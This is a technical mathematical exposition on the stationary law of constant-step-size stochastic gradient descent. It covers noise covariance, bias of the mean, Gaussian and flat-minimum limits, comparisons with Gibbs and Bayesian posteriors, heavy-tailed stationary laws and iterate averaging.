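For small steps, the mean excess loss is close to γ tr(C)/4, where C is the covariance matrix of the gradient noise at θ* and tr(C) is the sum of the noise variances over all parameters. This value doesn't depend on the curvature, because the iterate spreads further along a flat direction but the loss rises more slowly there, and the two effects cancel. Li and Wu prove the same formula for non-quadratic losses with several minima, at every minimum whose share of the probability does not vanish. With one parameter, the excess loss is approximately γs²/4 times the square of a standard normal variable, so its median is less than half its mean. Using a batch of b independent examples divides C by b, so doubling both the step size and the batch size leaves the excess loss unchanged to leading order.

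### The covariance equation

The outer product φ(θ) = (θ − θ*)(θ − θ*)ᵀ gives an equation for the whole matrix S = E(θ − θ*)(θ − θ*)ᵀ. For a quadratic loss with Hessian H (the matrix of second derivatives) it is

HS + SH − γHSH = γC̄,

where C̄ is the noise covariance averaged over the stationary law. Dieuleveut and colleagues show that this has exactly one solution S when γ is below 2/L. In coordinates along the eigenvectors of H, with curvatures hᵢ, the solution is

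Sᵢⱼ = γC̄ᵢⱼ / (hᵢ + hⱼ − γhᵢhⱼ).

This holds even if the stationary law has no density. In the Cantor example, h = 2 and the noise is ±2, so C̄ = 4 and the formula gives the variance of 1/2.

When the noise depends on θ, C̄ depends on the stationary law and so on S itself. For least squares one can still solve the equation, because the noise covariance is a quadratic function of θ. Take one parameter, a standard normal feature and label noise of variance σ². Then

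v = γσ²/(2 − 3γ).

At γ = 0.1 the stationary variance is 0.0588σ², compared with 0.0526σ² if the noise did not depend on θ. The variance grows without bound as γ approaches 2/3, the sharp step-size limit for this problem.

For a general smooth loss and a small step, the term with γ² is negligible and the noise is close to its value at the minimiser. What remains is the Lyapunov equation

HS + SH = γC.

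Li and Wu tested the local version of the equation on a two-parameter problem with two separate regions, each around one minimum, that SGD cannot leave. The equation predicts that the first coordinate has variance γ/75 around one minimum and γ/60 around the other. At γ = 0.0025, the measured variances divided by γ were 0.01336 and 0.01669, within about 0.2 per cent of the predictions. A single covariance matrix for both minima would have been wrong at both.

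### Why the mean misses the minimiser

On a quadratic loss the gradient is linear, so the gradient at the stationary mean equals the mean gradient, which is zero. The stationary mean is therefore exactly θ*, whatever the step size.

On other losses the two generally differ. Write m for the stationary mean and Y = θ − m for the fluctuation around it. The equation E∇f(m + Y) = 0 means that m is a critical point of the blurred loss

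E f(m + Y),

as a function of m with the distribution of Y held fixed. For a convex loss it is the minimiser. Blurring a lopsided valley moves its lowest point towards the gentler slope, so the stationary mean lies on that side.

A Taylor expansion gives the size of the shift. Near the minimiser,

∇f(θ) = H(θ − θ*) + ½f‴(θ*)[θ − θ*, θ − θ*] + higher-order terms,

where f‴ is the array of third derivatives, which here takes two vectors and returns one. The left side has mean zero, so taking expectations and solving for the first term on the right gives the stationary bias

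E θ − θ* ≈ −½ H⁻¹ f‴(θ*)[S].

Since S is proportional to γ for small steps, the bias is too. With one parameter and noise variance s² it is −γf‴s²/(4f″²).

Dieuleveut and colleagues omit the factor −1/2 from their theorem on this bias, in both the 2018 preprint and the 2020 journal version. As printed, the theorem doubles the size of the bias and reverses its sign. The factor appears in their proof and also follows from a second theorem in the same paper, which obtains long-run means from a function u that solves f′(θ)u′(θ) = θ − θ*. With one parameter, that theorem gives a bias of γs²u″(θ*)/2. Dividing θ − θ* by the expansion of f′ gives u″(θ*) = −f‴/(2f″²), so the bias is again −γf‴s²/(4f″²). The mean-shift theorem of Li and Wu includes the factor −1/2 explicitly. Sheshukova and colleagues (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with the Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*,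 prove that the mean is θ* + γΔ₁ plus an error of order γ^(3/2), assuming four derivatives of f rather than the five in the earlier theorem. Their proposition shows only that some vector Δ₁ exists, so it supports the order of the bias but does not determine the coefficient.

A worked case makes the sign easy to check. Let

f(θ) = log(1 + e^θ) − 0.85986θ + 0.05θ².

The first two terms are the average logistic loss for predicting an outcome that is "yes" 86 per cent of the time, with θ as the log-odds, and the last term penalises large values of θ. The minimiser is θ = ln 3 ≈ 1.099, which gives a predicted probability of 3/4. At the minimiser, f″ = 0.2875 and f‴ = −0.09375. The curvature decreases as θ increases, so f rises more gently to the right of the minimiser than to the left, and the stationary mean should lie to the right of the minimiser.

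With noise variance 1 and γ = 0.1, the Lyapunov equation gives a variance of 0.1/0.575 = 0.174 and a standard deviation of about 0.42. The bias is

−½ × (−0.09375/0.2875) × 0.174 = +0.028.

The printed theorem would give −0.057. Carrying the expansion one order further, for symmetric noise, raises the standard deviation slightly to 0.425 and leaves the bias at 0.028. (Sampling single outcomes would produce a noise variance of only 0.12, and the leading bias and variance would both shrink in proportion.)

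| Step size γ | Standard deviation | Bias | Bias ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.113 | 0.136 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.028 | 0.068 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.0028 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 0.042 | 0.00028 | 0.007 |

The bias is a small fraction of the spread at every step size in the table, so it can't be detected from a single iterate. It matters when many iterates are averaged, because averaging removes the fluctuations and leaves the bias. Dieuleveut and colleagues saw this in simulated logistic regression with ten million observations. Halving the step size γ roughly halved the excess loss at which individual iterates levelled off, as expected if that loss is proportional to γ. It cut the excess loss of the running average to about a quarter, as expected if the bias is proportional to γ, because the excess loss at the average position grows with the square of the bias. Richardson–Romberg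 extrapolation can cancel the leading term of the bias.

### The Gaussian limit

The mean and covariance do not determine the shape of the stationary law. As γ tends to zero, the law concentrates at θ*, so we have to rescale it to see a limiting shape. If the loss has positive curvature at the minimum, the right scaling factor is 1/√γ, and the law of (θ − θ*)/√γ tends to a Gaussian with mean zero. Pflug obtained a limit of this kind in 1986. *Stationary Behavior of Constant Stepsize SGD Type Algorithms* (Chen, Mou and Maguluri, 2021) gives a proof that again starts from the stationarity identity, this time with the oscillating test function e^(itθ).

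With one parameter the calculation is short. Let Y = (θ − θ*)/√γ. One step changes it to approximately (1 − γh)Y − √γsξ, where ξ has mean 0 and variance 1 but any shape. Expanding e^(itY) over this step and keeping the terms of order γ gives

ithE[Y e^(itY)] + ½s²t²E e^(itY) = 0.

Write ψ(t) for E e^(itY), the characteristic function, which determines a distribution completely. Since E[Y e^(itY)] = −iψ′(t), the equation becomes

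ψ′(t) = −(s²t/2h) ψ(t),

and its solution with ψ(0) = 1 is exp(−s²t²/(4h)). This is the characteristic function of a Gaussian with variance s²/(2h). Only the mean and variance of the noise have survived, because all its higher moments come with higher powers of γ. The reason is the same as in the central limit theorem: the stationary iterate is a weighted sum of past noise terms, and when γ is small, about 1/(γh) of them carry appreciable weight.

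In the Cantor example, the stationary law has excess kurtosis −1.6 at γ = 1/3, compared with 0 for a Gaussian. With the same two losses and γ = 0.01, the excess kurtosis is −0.04, although the gradient noise still takes only two values.

Chen and colleagues assume that the loss is strongly convex and that the noise has the same distribution everywhere. With several parameters, they also need to assume that the corresponding equation has only one solution, though they relax this assumption in some cases.

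A Gaussian limit does not by itself justify the covariance formula. Li and Wu give the example of a mixture that puts probability 1 − 1/R² on a standard Gaussian and 1/R² on the point R. As R grows, the mixture converges to the standard Gaussian, because the point's probability vanishes. But its second moment tends to 2, since the point always contributes R² × 1/R² = 1. Li and Wu rule this out for SGD with the descent inequality behind the drift condition. Its average over the stationary law equals exactly what the Gaussian limits account for, so rare excursions add nothing. The argument needs only a finite noise variance.

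### How accurate is the Gaussian?

A limit theorem does not bound the error at a fixed step size γ. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation*, prove such a bound for strongly convex losses with additive noise that has a finite third moment: the W₁ distance between the magnified law and its Gaussian limit is at most of order √γ log(1/γ). Seo (2026), in *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD*, removes the logarithm when the noise is bounded. Seo compares the chain with a Gaussian chain over about 1/γ steps, which is just long enough for SGD to contract distances by a fixed factor. Seo then uses this contraction to extend the comparison to the stationary law.

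No general bound can be of smaller order than √γ, because of the stationary bias. The W₁ distance between two laws is at least the difference between their means. The Gaussian limit has mean zero, while the bias is proportional to γ and so becomes proportional to √γ after magnification by 1/√γ. In the logistic example the magnified mean is 0.28√γ, so a distance below 0.01 requires γ below about 0.0012.

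Seo's own lower bound uses dependent noise that takes the values ±1 and ±2, with a symmetric distribution and no correlation between different times. The Gaussian approximation still has an error of order √γ, which comes from a third-order dependence between neighbouring noise terms. With independent draws from the same distribution, the test function used to detect the error has mean zero, so this example applies to data streams with memory, not to independent sampling.

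For probabilities of large deviations the guarantees are much weaker. Once SGD has forgotten its start, Wang and colleagues bound the error in the probability that the iterate lies more than a beyond θ* in a given direction by a constant times

γ^(3/4) √log(1/γ) / a.

At a distance of two standard deviations, a is proportional to √γ, so the bound shrinks only like γ^(1/4), up to the logarithm. Making the bound ten times smaller requires a step size at least ten thousand times smaller. Further out, the bound can exceed the Gaussian probability by many orders of magnitude, which makes it too loose to estimate the probability of rare events.

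We should not expect a Gaussian approximation to be accurate far from the minimum, where the shape of the noise matters. For example, if f(θ) = θ²/2 and the noise is ±1, the update is θ ↦ (1 − γ)θ ± γ, so the stationary law lies entirely between −1 and 1. At γ = 0.1, the Gaussian with the same variance puts a probability of about 0.000013 outside that interval. The absolute error is tiny, but the relative error is infinite because the true probability is zero.

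Both error bounds also assume that the noise does not depend on θ, which is usually false for minibatch noise. Li and Wu's mixture theorem allows this dependence but gives no general rate for the Wasserstein distance.

### Minima that are flatter than a quadratic

The scale √γ comes from positive curvature at the minimum. Suppose instead that f(θ) = |θ|ᵐ/m near the minimum, with m above 2, and that the loss grows quadratically further out so that SGD stays stable. The fluctuation-dissipation relation then gives, for small γ,

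E|θ|ᵐ ≈ γs²/2.

Typical distances from the minimiser are therefore of order γ^(1/m), which is much larger than √γ. The excess loss is γs²/(2m), still proportional to γ.

| Step size γ | Standard deviation, m = 2 | Standard deviation, m = 4 | Excess loss, m = 2 | Excess loss, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.22 | 0.0025 | 0.00125 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0071 | 0.069 | 0.000025 | 0.0000125 |

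With s = 1, reducing the step size a hundredfold cuts the spread tenfold at the quadratic minimum but only about threefold at the quartic one. The loss falls a hundredfold at both, so someone watching the loss would see nothing unusual at the quartic minimum, even though the parameters are far less well determined there.

The limit is no longer Gaussian either. Chen and colleagues found this numerically for a quartic loss, and Wang and colleagues derived the limit for one parameter, assuming two conjectures. Zhang and colleagues then proved the result without these assumptions and for any number of parameters. The rescaled iterate γ^(−1/m)(θ − θ*) converges in law to the stationary distribution of a diffusion whose drift towards the centre grows as the distance to the power m − 1. They do not bound the error at finite γ.

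With one parameter and m = 4, the limiting density is proportional to exp(−z⁴/(2s²)). It has a flatter top and much thinner tails than a Gaussian. Its kurtosis is 2.19 instead of 3, and a draw falls more than three standard deviations from the mean with probability 0.000005, compared with 0.0027 for a Gaussian.

Flat minima can arise in ordinary statistics. The loss for estimating a median has curvature equal to the density of the data at the median, so the curvature is zero when the data fall into two clusters with zero density between them. Zhang and colleagues take a distribution function that crosses 1/2 like ½ ± ½|x|^(m−1) and average two observations per step. The chain takes values on a finite grid, so they can compute its stationary law exactly. The root mean square error scales as the predicted γ^(1/m), and E|θ|ᵐ/γ approaches 1/8, as the fluctuation-dissipation relation predicts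 for this noise. The calculation illustrates the mechanism, but their theorem does not cover it because the sample loss has a kink.

The guaranteed contraction factor of 1 − cγ^(m−1) is probably pessimistic for typical runs. Near the minimiser, the curvature is too small to draw two copies of the iteration together until noise pushes them away. One step of noise moves them by about γ, where the curvature is of order γ^(m−2), and the next step then shrinks their gap by a fraction of order γ × γ^(m−2) = γ^(m−1), which accounts for the exponent. But a stationary iterate is usually at distance γ^(1/m) from the minimiser, where the curvature is much larger. The time scale of the limiting diffusion suggests that forgetting the starting point takes about γ^(−(2 − 2/m)) steps. For m = 4 and γ = 0.01, this is of order 1,000 steps, while the guarantee gives order 1,000,000, both up to constants.

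If the loss is a sum of one-parameter functions with different exponents, each parameter fluctuates on its own scale. If we rescale every parameter's deviation from its minimiser by the factor suited to the flattest parameter, all the less flat ones shrink to their minimisers.

### SGD does not sample from the Gibbs law

A Gibbs law at temperature T has a density proportional to e^(−f/T), so it favours low loss and depends on nothing else about the problem. SGD seems to produce one in the examples so far. With one parameter and constant noise, both the Gaussian limit and the limit at flat minima agree with

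exp(−2f(θ)/(γs²)),

which is a Gibbs law with T = γs²/2. Ozgul, Herman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization of Nonconvex Functions*, use the same correspondence with several parameters, for SGD with independent unit Gaussian noise in every direction. SGD is then a discretised version of a diffusion whose stationary density is proportional to exp(−2f/γ).

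The temperature in SGD is proportional to the step size γ, whereas in stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics it is fixed. As γ shrinks, the stationary law of SGD therefore concentrates on critical points of the loss instead of approaching a Gibbs law at a fixed temperature.

Even with ideal noise, the stationary law of SGD only approximately matches a Gibbs law. The mean gradient is zero under the Gibbs law too, as integration by parts shows. But the Gibbs law's fluctuation-dissipation relation has only the noise on the right-hand side, while SGD's also has the term γE‖∇f(θ)‖², which comes from overshooting. On a quadratic, this term increases the variance by a factor 1/(1 − γh/2). With h = 1, the variance is 5 per cent larger than under the Gibbs law at γ = 0.1 and 20 times as large at γ = 1.9.

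SGD differs more seriously from a Gibbs law when the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Under a Gibbs law, the variance along a direction of curvature h is T/h, so flatter directions always have a larger spread. For SGD with step size γ, the variance is γ times the noise variance in that direction, divided by 2h. If the curvatures are 1 and 0.01 and γ = 0.01, which direction has the larger spread depends on the noise variances.

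| Noise variance in the steep and flat directions | SGD variance, steep | SGD variance, flat | Flat ÷ steep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 1 and 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 1 and 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

A Gibbs law would have a ratio of 100 in every row. The middle row matters most because, for a correctly specified statistical model, the noise covariance at the minimum is proportional to the curvature. The stationary law then has the same spread in every direction, even though the loss forms a long, narrow valley.

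When the noise variance depends on the parameter, the stationary law can favor a minimum with higher loss, which a Gibbs law never does. Suppose that one parameter has two minima separated by a ridge. The deeper one lies 1 below the ridge, in a region where the noise variance is 4, and the shallower one lies 0.5 below it, where the noise variance is 1. In the diffusion approximation, the density at a minimum increases with its depth below the ridge divided by the noise variance, which is 0.25 for the deeper minimum and 0.5 for the shallower one. At γ = 0.05, the density at the shallower minimum exceeds the density at the deeper one by a factor of order e¹⁰, or about 20,000.

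### Is SGD approximate Bayesian inference?

Bayes's rule combines a prior distribution over parameters with n observations to give a posterior distribution, whose spread measures the remaining uncertainty about the parameters. If f is the average negative log-likelihood and the prior is flat, the posterior density is proportional to e^(−nf), a Gibbs law at temperature 1/n. Sampling from it usually takes a lot of computation. In 2017, Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei proposed running SGD at a well-chosen constant step size and treating the iterates as approximate posterior samples.

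They model SGD near the minimum as a diffusion on a quadratic loss with constant Gaussian noise, so that its law is a Gaussian with the covariance from the Lyapunov equation. The posterior there is also nearly Gaussian, with covariance H⁻¹/n. Choosing γ to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the SGD law to the posterior (a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another) gives

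γ = 2bd/(n tr C),

where d is the number of parameters and b the batch size. The formula is appealing because it needs no knowledge of the Hessian, and it has the right dependence on n: more data call for a smaller step.

However, it fits only one number, while the posterior has a whole covariance matrix. Take a correctly specified linear regression with 10,000 examples, label noise of variance 1, batch size 1 and curvatures of 1 and 0.01. The posterior standard deviations are 0.01 in the steep direction and 0.1 in the flat one. The gradient noise covariance equals the Hessian, so the best step size is 0.0004 and the SGD standard deviation is 0.014 in both directions. SGD therefore overstates the uncertainty in the steep direction by 40 per cent and understates it in the flat direction by a factor of seven. A 95 per cent interval from SGD for the flat parameter would have a posterior probability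 of only 22 per cent.

The run is also slow, taking about 1.2 million steps, or 116 passes through the data, at this step size to remove 99 per cent of the initial offset in the flat direction. Samples from a shorter run would still reflect the starting point.

Multiplying each gradient by a matrix P before the step can repair both problems. Setting the covariance of the modified chain equal to H⁻¹/n and solving for P gives

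γP = (2b/n) C⁻¹.

The Gaussian approximation to SGD then matches the Gaussian approximation to the posterior in every direction. In the regression example C = H, so the offset in every direction shrinks by a fraction 2b/n per step and falls by 99 per cent in 2.3 passes, however uneven the curvatures are. This match requires an estimate of the inverse noise covariance, a d × d matrix that would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Keeping only the diagonal brings back some of the errors in shape.

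Once the covariances match, the posterior mean differs from the minimiser by the same amount as SGD's stationary mean, to leading order. This is because the bias formula uses only the covariance and the fact that the gradient has mean zero, which is true under both distributions.

The proposal works best as a calibrated approximation for models with moderately many parameters, ample data and a single well-curved minimum. Dieuleveut and colleagues treat this use of the stationary law as separate from optimisation. The results above support that distinction, because the spread of SGD depends on the user's choice of step size and matches the uncertainty in the data only after careful tuning. When a model fits every example exactly, tuning cannot help, because SGD can converge to a single parameter vector even where the posterior is still spread over many.

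## Can a stationary law exist and still have infinite variance?

In least squares with one standard normal feature and label noise, the stationary variance grows without bound as the step size γ approaches 2/3. For step sizes between 2/3 and about 2.42, the distribution of the SGD iterates still converges to a stationary law, but that law has infinite variance, even though the feature and the label noise are Gaussian.

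### How random curvature makes a heavy tail

Measure θ from the minimiser, so that θ* = 0. On an example with feature Z and label noise ε, the gradient is Z²θ − Zε, and one SGD step is

θ′ = Mθ + q, with M = 1 − γZ² and q = γZε.

Each step multiplies the existing error by M and adds fresh noise q. If Z² is above 2/γ, then |M| is above 1, and apart from the fresh noise the iterate overshoots the minimiser and lands further away than it started. At γ = 1 this happens on 16 per cent of draws. In a typical run the other draws more than offset this. The mean of log|M| is −0.42, so the influence of the starting point shrinks by about a third per step. But the mean of M² is 2, so the mean squared error roughly doubles at every step. For runs that start at the minimiser, the mean squared error after 20 steps is about a million σ², almost all of it due to very rare runs.

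A short calculation gives the shape of the tail. Suppose that under the stationary law P(|θ| > t) is close to ct⁻ᵃ for large t. Far out, q is negligible, so the next iterate exceeds t when |θ| exceeds t/|M|, which has probability ct⁻ᵃ|M|ᵃ. Averaging over M must give back the same tail, and therefore

E|M|ᵃ = 1.

The tail index is the positive solution a of E|M|ᵃ = 1. As a function of a, E|M|ᵃ is convex and equals 1 at a = 0. Its slope there is E log|M|, which is negative, so it falls at first. If |M| can exceed 1, E|M|ᵃ eventually rises and normally passes through 1 exactly once more. Stationary moments of order below the tail index are finite, and those at or above it are infinite.

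Harry Kesten proved a theorem of this kind for random matrices in 1973, and Charles Goldie developed a more general method in 1991. With one parameter, the conditions are that E log|M| is negative, that some a > 0 solves E|M|ᵃ = 1, and that E|q|ᵃ and E|M|ᵃ log⁺|M| are finite, where log⁺ is the positive part of the logarithm. The values of log|M| must not all be multiples of a single number, and the maps must not all share a fixed point. Under these conditions, tᵃP(|θ| > t) tends to a positive constant as t grows.

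| Step size γ | Tail index | Stationary mean | Stationary variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.3 | finite | finite |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | finite | finite |
| 2/3 | 2 | finite | infinite |
| 1 | 1.09 | finite | infinite |
| 2 | 0.17 | undefined | undefined |
| 2.5 | no stationary law | – | – |

At γ = 1, E|M| is 0.97, just below 1, so the stationary law still has a finite mean. The mean stops being finite at a step size of about 1.05. At γ = 0.1 the tail is still a power law, but the power law starts so far out that the Gaussian approximation describes all the iterates one would see in practice.

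The condition about fixed points excludes interpolation, where the stationary law can be a point mass even though high moments of the iterate grow without limit during the run. *Tight High Probability Bounds for Linear Stochastic Approximation with Fixed Stepsize* (Durmus, Moulines and colleagues, 2021) shows that with additive noise, high moments of the stationary law can be infinite too. In its example, the gradient has Gaussian noise and the curvature is 1 or −1 at random, more often 1. With curvature 1 three quarters of the time and γ = 0.1, the tail index is about 12.

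A finite dataset can also produce a heavy tail. The two equally likely maps with slopes 0.2 and 1.2 have index 3.8. A streak of k draws of the steeper map has probability 2⁻ᵏ and multiplies an error by 1.2ᵏ, so the chance that an error grows by a factor t is about t to the power −log 2/log 1.2, or t⁻³·⁸.

### Step size, batch size and dimension

With several parameters M becomes a matrix, and the index depends on products of many such matrices. If the features are independent Gaussians with equal variance s², the problem simplifies, because a step stretches errors in every direction by the same random law. Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, show that the index then solves E‖Me₁‖ᵃ = 1 for a single unit vector e₁. For a batch of b fresh examples and d parameters,

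E‖Me₁‖² = 1 − 2γs² + γ²s⁴(d + b + 1)/b,

so the variance becomes infinite at

γ = 2b/(s²(d + b + 1)).

The step size must be below 2/3 for the variance to be finite when b = d = s = 1. With 100 parameters, this threshold drops to 0.0196 for batch size 1 and 0.18 for batch size 10, whereas descent along the exact gradient converges for any step below 2. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues also prove that the tail index falls as the dimension rises. While the index is at least 1, it also falls with larger steps or feature variance and rises with larger batches.

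Damek and Mentemeier (2024), in *Analysing heavy-tail properties of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found gaps in these proofs. One argument relies on M having a density on the space of all d × d matrices, but M is symmetric, and symmetric matrices have zero volume in that space. They instead assume that M is invertible, that the products of the matrices preserve no cone and no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces, and that some product has a single dominant direction. These geometric conditions can hold for a finite dataset.

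Damek and Mentemeier also show that the moment of order a, which is infinite in the limit, grows in proportion to the number of steps k; the earlier bound allowed growth like kᵃ. After any fixed number of steps, the tail is still lighter than that of the stationary law. The sample variance from a simulation at γ = 1 will therefore always be finite, but it does not converge as the simulation gets longer.

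In 2020, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues tested the predictions on synthetic regression with 100 parameters, varying the step size from 0.02 to 0.2 and the batch size from 1 to 20. For each setting, they made 1,600 runs of 1,000 iterations and estimated the index from averages over the second half of each run. As predicted, the estimates fell as the step size increased and rose as the batch size increased. Some were below 1.

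Their own formulas cast doubt on the smallest of these estimates. With fresh data and batch size 1, E log‖Me₁‖ turns positive before γ reaches 0.0197, so SGD has no stationary law at any step size in the tested range. At γ = 0.2, the error in a typical run grows by more than half at every iteration. The experiment reused a fixed dataset, which may shift these limits somewhat, but a low estimate in such a setting probably measures divergence. By the same calculation, the range of step sizes that give a stationary law with infinite variance can be very narrow. With one parameter, the upper end is 3.6 times the lower end, but with 100 parameters and batch size 1, it is about 0.1 per cent higher than the lower end.

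### Beyond least squares

Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, give a criterion that does not need linear gradients. If there are fixed positive δ and p such that, from any point, the next step multiplies the iterate's distance from the origin by more than 1 + δ with probability at least p, then any stationary law the chain converges to has a heavy tail. As with the two maps, this is because k such steps in a row have probability at least pᵏ and multiply the distance by at least (1 + δ)ᵏ.

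They also prove upper and lower power-law bounds for Lipschitz updates, but under strict conditions. The lower bound requires that a step can stretch every direction at once when the iterate is far away. This never happens in linear regression with fewer examples per batch than parameters, because each step leaves some direction unchanged. Damek and Mentemeier's theorem doesn't need this condition because it considers products of matrices instead of the worst direction of each one. *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent* (2024) gives explicit upper and lower bounds on the tail index for a continuous-time model of SGD.

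The evidence for neural networks is indirect. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues trained three-layer networks on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps and averaged the last 1,000 iterates. They treated the weights in each layer as independent draws from one heavy-tailed law. The estimated tail index fell as γ/b rose. In a larger convolutional network with ten million parameters, layers 2 to 8 followed this pattern, while layers 1, 9 and 10 looked Gaussian. The method measures how unevenly sized the weights are within a run, which matches the tail of the stationary law only if the weights in a layer are independent and identically distributed and the run has become stationary.

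### Gradients that already have infinite variance

Heavy tails can also enter through q. If the gradient noise itself has infinite variance, then the iterate has infinite variance after a single step, whatever γ is. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Tail Laws for Nonlinear SGD with Infinite-Variance Gradients*, work out how likely large errors are in this case. Let the noise at the minimiser have tail index t between 1 and 2, and let v be a direction with curvature h. After a long run with a small step,

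P(error along v exceeds u) ≈ P(noise along v exceeds u/γ) / (thγ).

A large error almost always comes from one large shock. A shock that arrived j steps ago has shrunk by a factor of about e^(−γhj), so it must have been about e^(γhj) times larger to produce the same error now. Summing the probabilities of such shocks over all j gives the factor 1/(thγ). The theorem allows some non-convexity, as long as the gradient pulls towards θ* from everywhere. It also applies to error levels u that shrink slowly as γ shrinks.

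Here a smaller step leaves the tail index at t and only lowers the probability of a large error, in proportion to γ^(t−1) for a pure power law. It would raise the index if random curvature caused the tail. Averaging b gradients multiplies the probability by b^(1−t), because any of the b gradients can carry a shock, but the shock must be b times as large to have the same effect. For t = 1.5, a batch of four halves the probability and a batch of sixteen quarters it. In simulations with ten parameters and 300,000 runs per setting, Li and colleagues measured factors of 0.487 and 0.252. At three step sizes, their one-shock formula predicted the 99.9 per cent quantile of the excess loss to within 11 per cent, while Gaussian fits were too low by factors of 37, 61 and 120.

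Random curvature can amplify these shocks. In regression with 10 and with 100 parameters and γd = 1, large errors were about 4.3 times as frequent as a formula with fixed curvature predicts. Including the random curvature in the formula reduced the ratio of observed to predicted frequency to 1.14 with 10 parameters and 1.08 with 100. At γd = 0.1, the fixed-curvature formula was accurate to within 12 per cent.

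### What keeps the tails light

Merad and Gaïffas prove that, for strongly convex losses, the stationary law can inherit light tails from the gradient noise. Suppose the size of the noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tail falls at least as fast as a Gaussian's, with the same constant K at every θ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ under the stationary law,

‖θ − θ*‖ ≤ K √(8γ log(e/δ)/μ).

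A cruder argument, which adds up the sizes of past noise terms after shrinkage, gives a radius proportional to K/μ however small the step is. Merad and Gaïffas obtain the factor √γ by also using the noise's zero mean. With K = μ = 1 and γ = 0.1, the radius is 2.1 for a failure probability of 1 per cent and 3.4 for one in a million. Under a power law with index 2.9, the same change in probability would multiply the radius by about 24.

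Least squares with Gaussian features violates the assumption about K, because the noise contains the term (EZ² − Z²)θ, which grows with the distance from the minimiser. If the noise has enough finite moments and grows at most linearly, with slope K₁, Merad and Gaïffas can guarantee j finite stationary moments only for step sizes up to μ/(j(μ² + K₁²)). They suggest either projecting the iterate back onto a bounded region after each step, which can shift the stationary mean away from θ*, or using batches so large that the run probably stays near θ* for a fixed number of steps. With 100 parameters, 100,000 steps, a 1 per cent failure probability and the other constants set to 1, their condition requires batches of about 183,000 examples.

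Noise that grows with distance does not always produce a heavy tail. In the linear recursion, the tail depends on whether the random factor M can exceed 1 in absolute value. If |M| is at most 1 on every sample and q has an exponential tail, the stationary law also has an exponential tail, according to Hodgkinson and Mahoney's summary of the classical results. Durmus and colleagues show that all moments stay bounded if the update on every sample contracts by a fixed amount in one common norm. Regression with weight decay and bounded features meets this condition for small steps, even though its noise grows with distance.

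This is why finite data and fresh data can give different tails. With 1,000 draws of a standard normal feature Z and γ = 0.1, an example stretches errors only if Z² exceeds 20, and there is a 99 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 does. In that case every map contracts and the stationary law lies in a bounded interval, so it has no tail, while fresh data from the same source give a tail index of 17.3. At γ = 1, about 157 of the examples stretch errors, so the stationary law for the finite dataset has a heavy tail too. In the one-parameter regression experiments in *Approximate Heavy Tails in Offline (Multi-Pass) Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), the tails grew heavier as the dataset grew, approaching those for fresh data. The separable losses with absorbing regions cannot produce heavy tails either, because each stationary law lies in a bounded region.

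Bounded steps also keep the tails light. Quantile estimation is an extreme case, in which an outlier moves the estimate no further than any other observation does. For the median, Wei and colleagues derive the exact ratio between the stationary probabilities of neighbouring grid points. Moving one point to the right multiplies the probability by (1 − F)/F′, where F and F′ are the fractions of the data at or below the old and new points. Even for data from a standard Cauchy distribution, which has no mean, this ratio is only about 0.03 at a distance of 10 from the median, so the estimate has a much lighter tail than the data.

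### Do heavy tails explain generalisation?

Small batches and large steps often produce networks that perform better on unseen data, and in theory they also make the tails heavier. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues suggest that the heavy tails partly explain the better performance. They cite earlier work that links better test performance to heavy-tailed weight matrices and to a lower effective dimension of the iterates. Hodgkinson and Mahoney more cautiously describe a correlation between the factors that make tails heavier and those that improve generalisation.

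Their experiments address a related question, whether multiplicative noise helps SGD explore. On a one-parameter loss with many valleys, they ran a million steps with each kind of noise. Both heavy-tailed additive noise and multiplicative noise let the iterate jump between valleys, but only multiplicative noise kept it close to the minima between jumps. In a small network with 16 hidden units, SGD appeared to jump between basins, while gradient descent with additive noise of similar covariance did not. Neither experiment shows that the parameters SGD reaches generalise better.

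The regression theory cannot settle the matter either, because its exact results on step size and batch size assume fresh data at every step, so there is no training set to overfit and no generalisation gap to explain. In that setting the heavy tail only does harm, though a typical iterate may still be good. Because the loss is quadratic, a tail index of 2 or less makes the expected test loss infinite.

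For networks trained on a fixed dataset, it is hard to isolate the effect of heavy tails on generalisation. Changing γ/b alters the tail index, but it also alters the ordinary variance of the iterates and may change which minima SGD reaches. A convincing test would change the tails while holding the noise variance and γ/b fixed, then measure test error. Neither of the 2020 papers includes such a test in its main experiments, so the claim that heavy tails cause better generalisation remains a hypothesis based on correlations.

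## What do averages over a long run converge to, and how uncertain are they?

The average of SGD iterates converges as the run gets longer, even though individual iterates stay noisy. In the solvable chain with h = s = 1 and γ = 0.1, a late iterate has a standard deviation of 0.23, while the average of 10,000 successive iterates has a standard deviation of 0.01. Averaging the iterates is called Polyak–Ruppert averaging, after Boris Polyak and David Ruppert, who developed it around 1990.

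Write θ̄ₖ for the average of the first k iterates. The law of large numbers for the SGD chain states that

(φ(θ₀) + φ(θ₁) + … + φ(θₖ₋₁))/k → ∫φ dπᵧ

with probability one, whatever the starting point. When Harris's theorem applies, this holds for every function φ with a finite mean under πᵧ. When the proof of ergodicity uses contraction, it holds for every φ that does not change too steeply. With φ(θ) = θ, the limit is the stationary mean, m. With φ = f, it is the mean loss under πᵧ, which is not the loss at the mean. In the solvable chain the average of the losses tends to 0.026, but the loss at the averaged parameters tends to 0.

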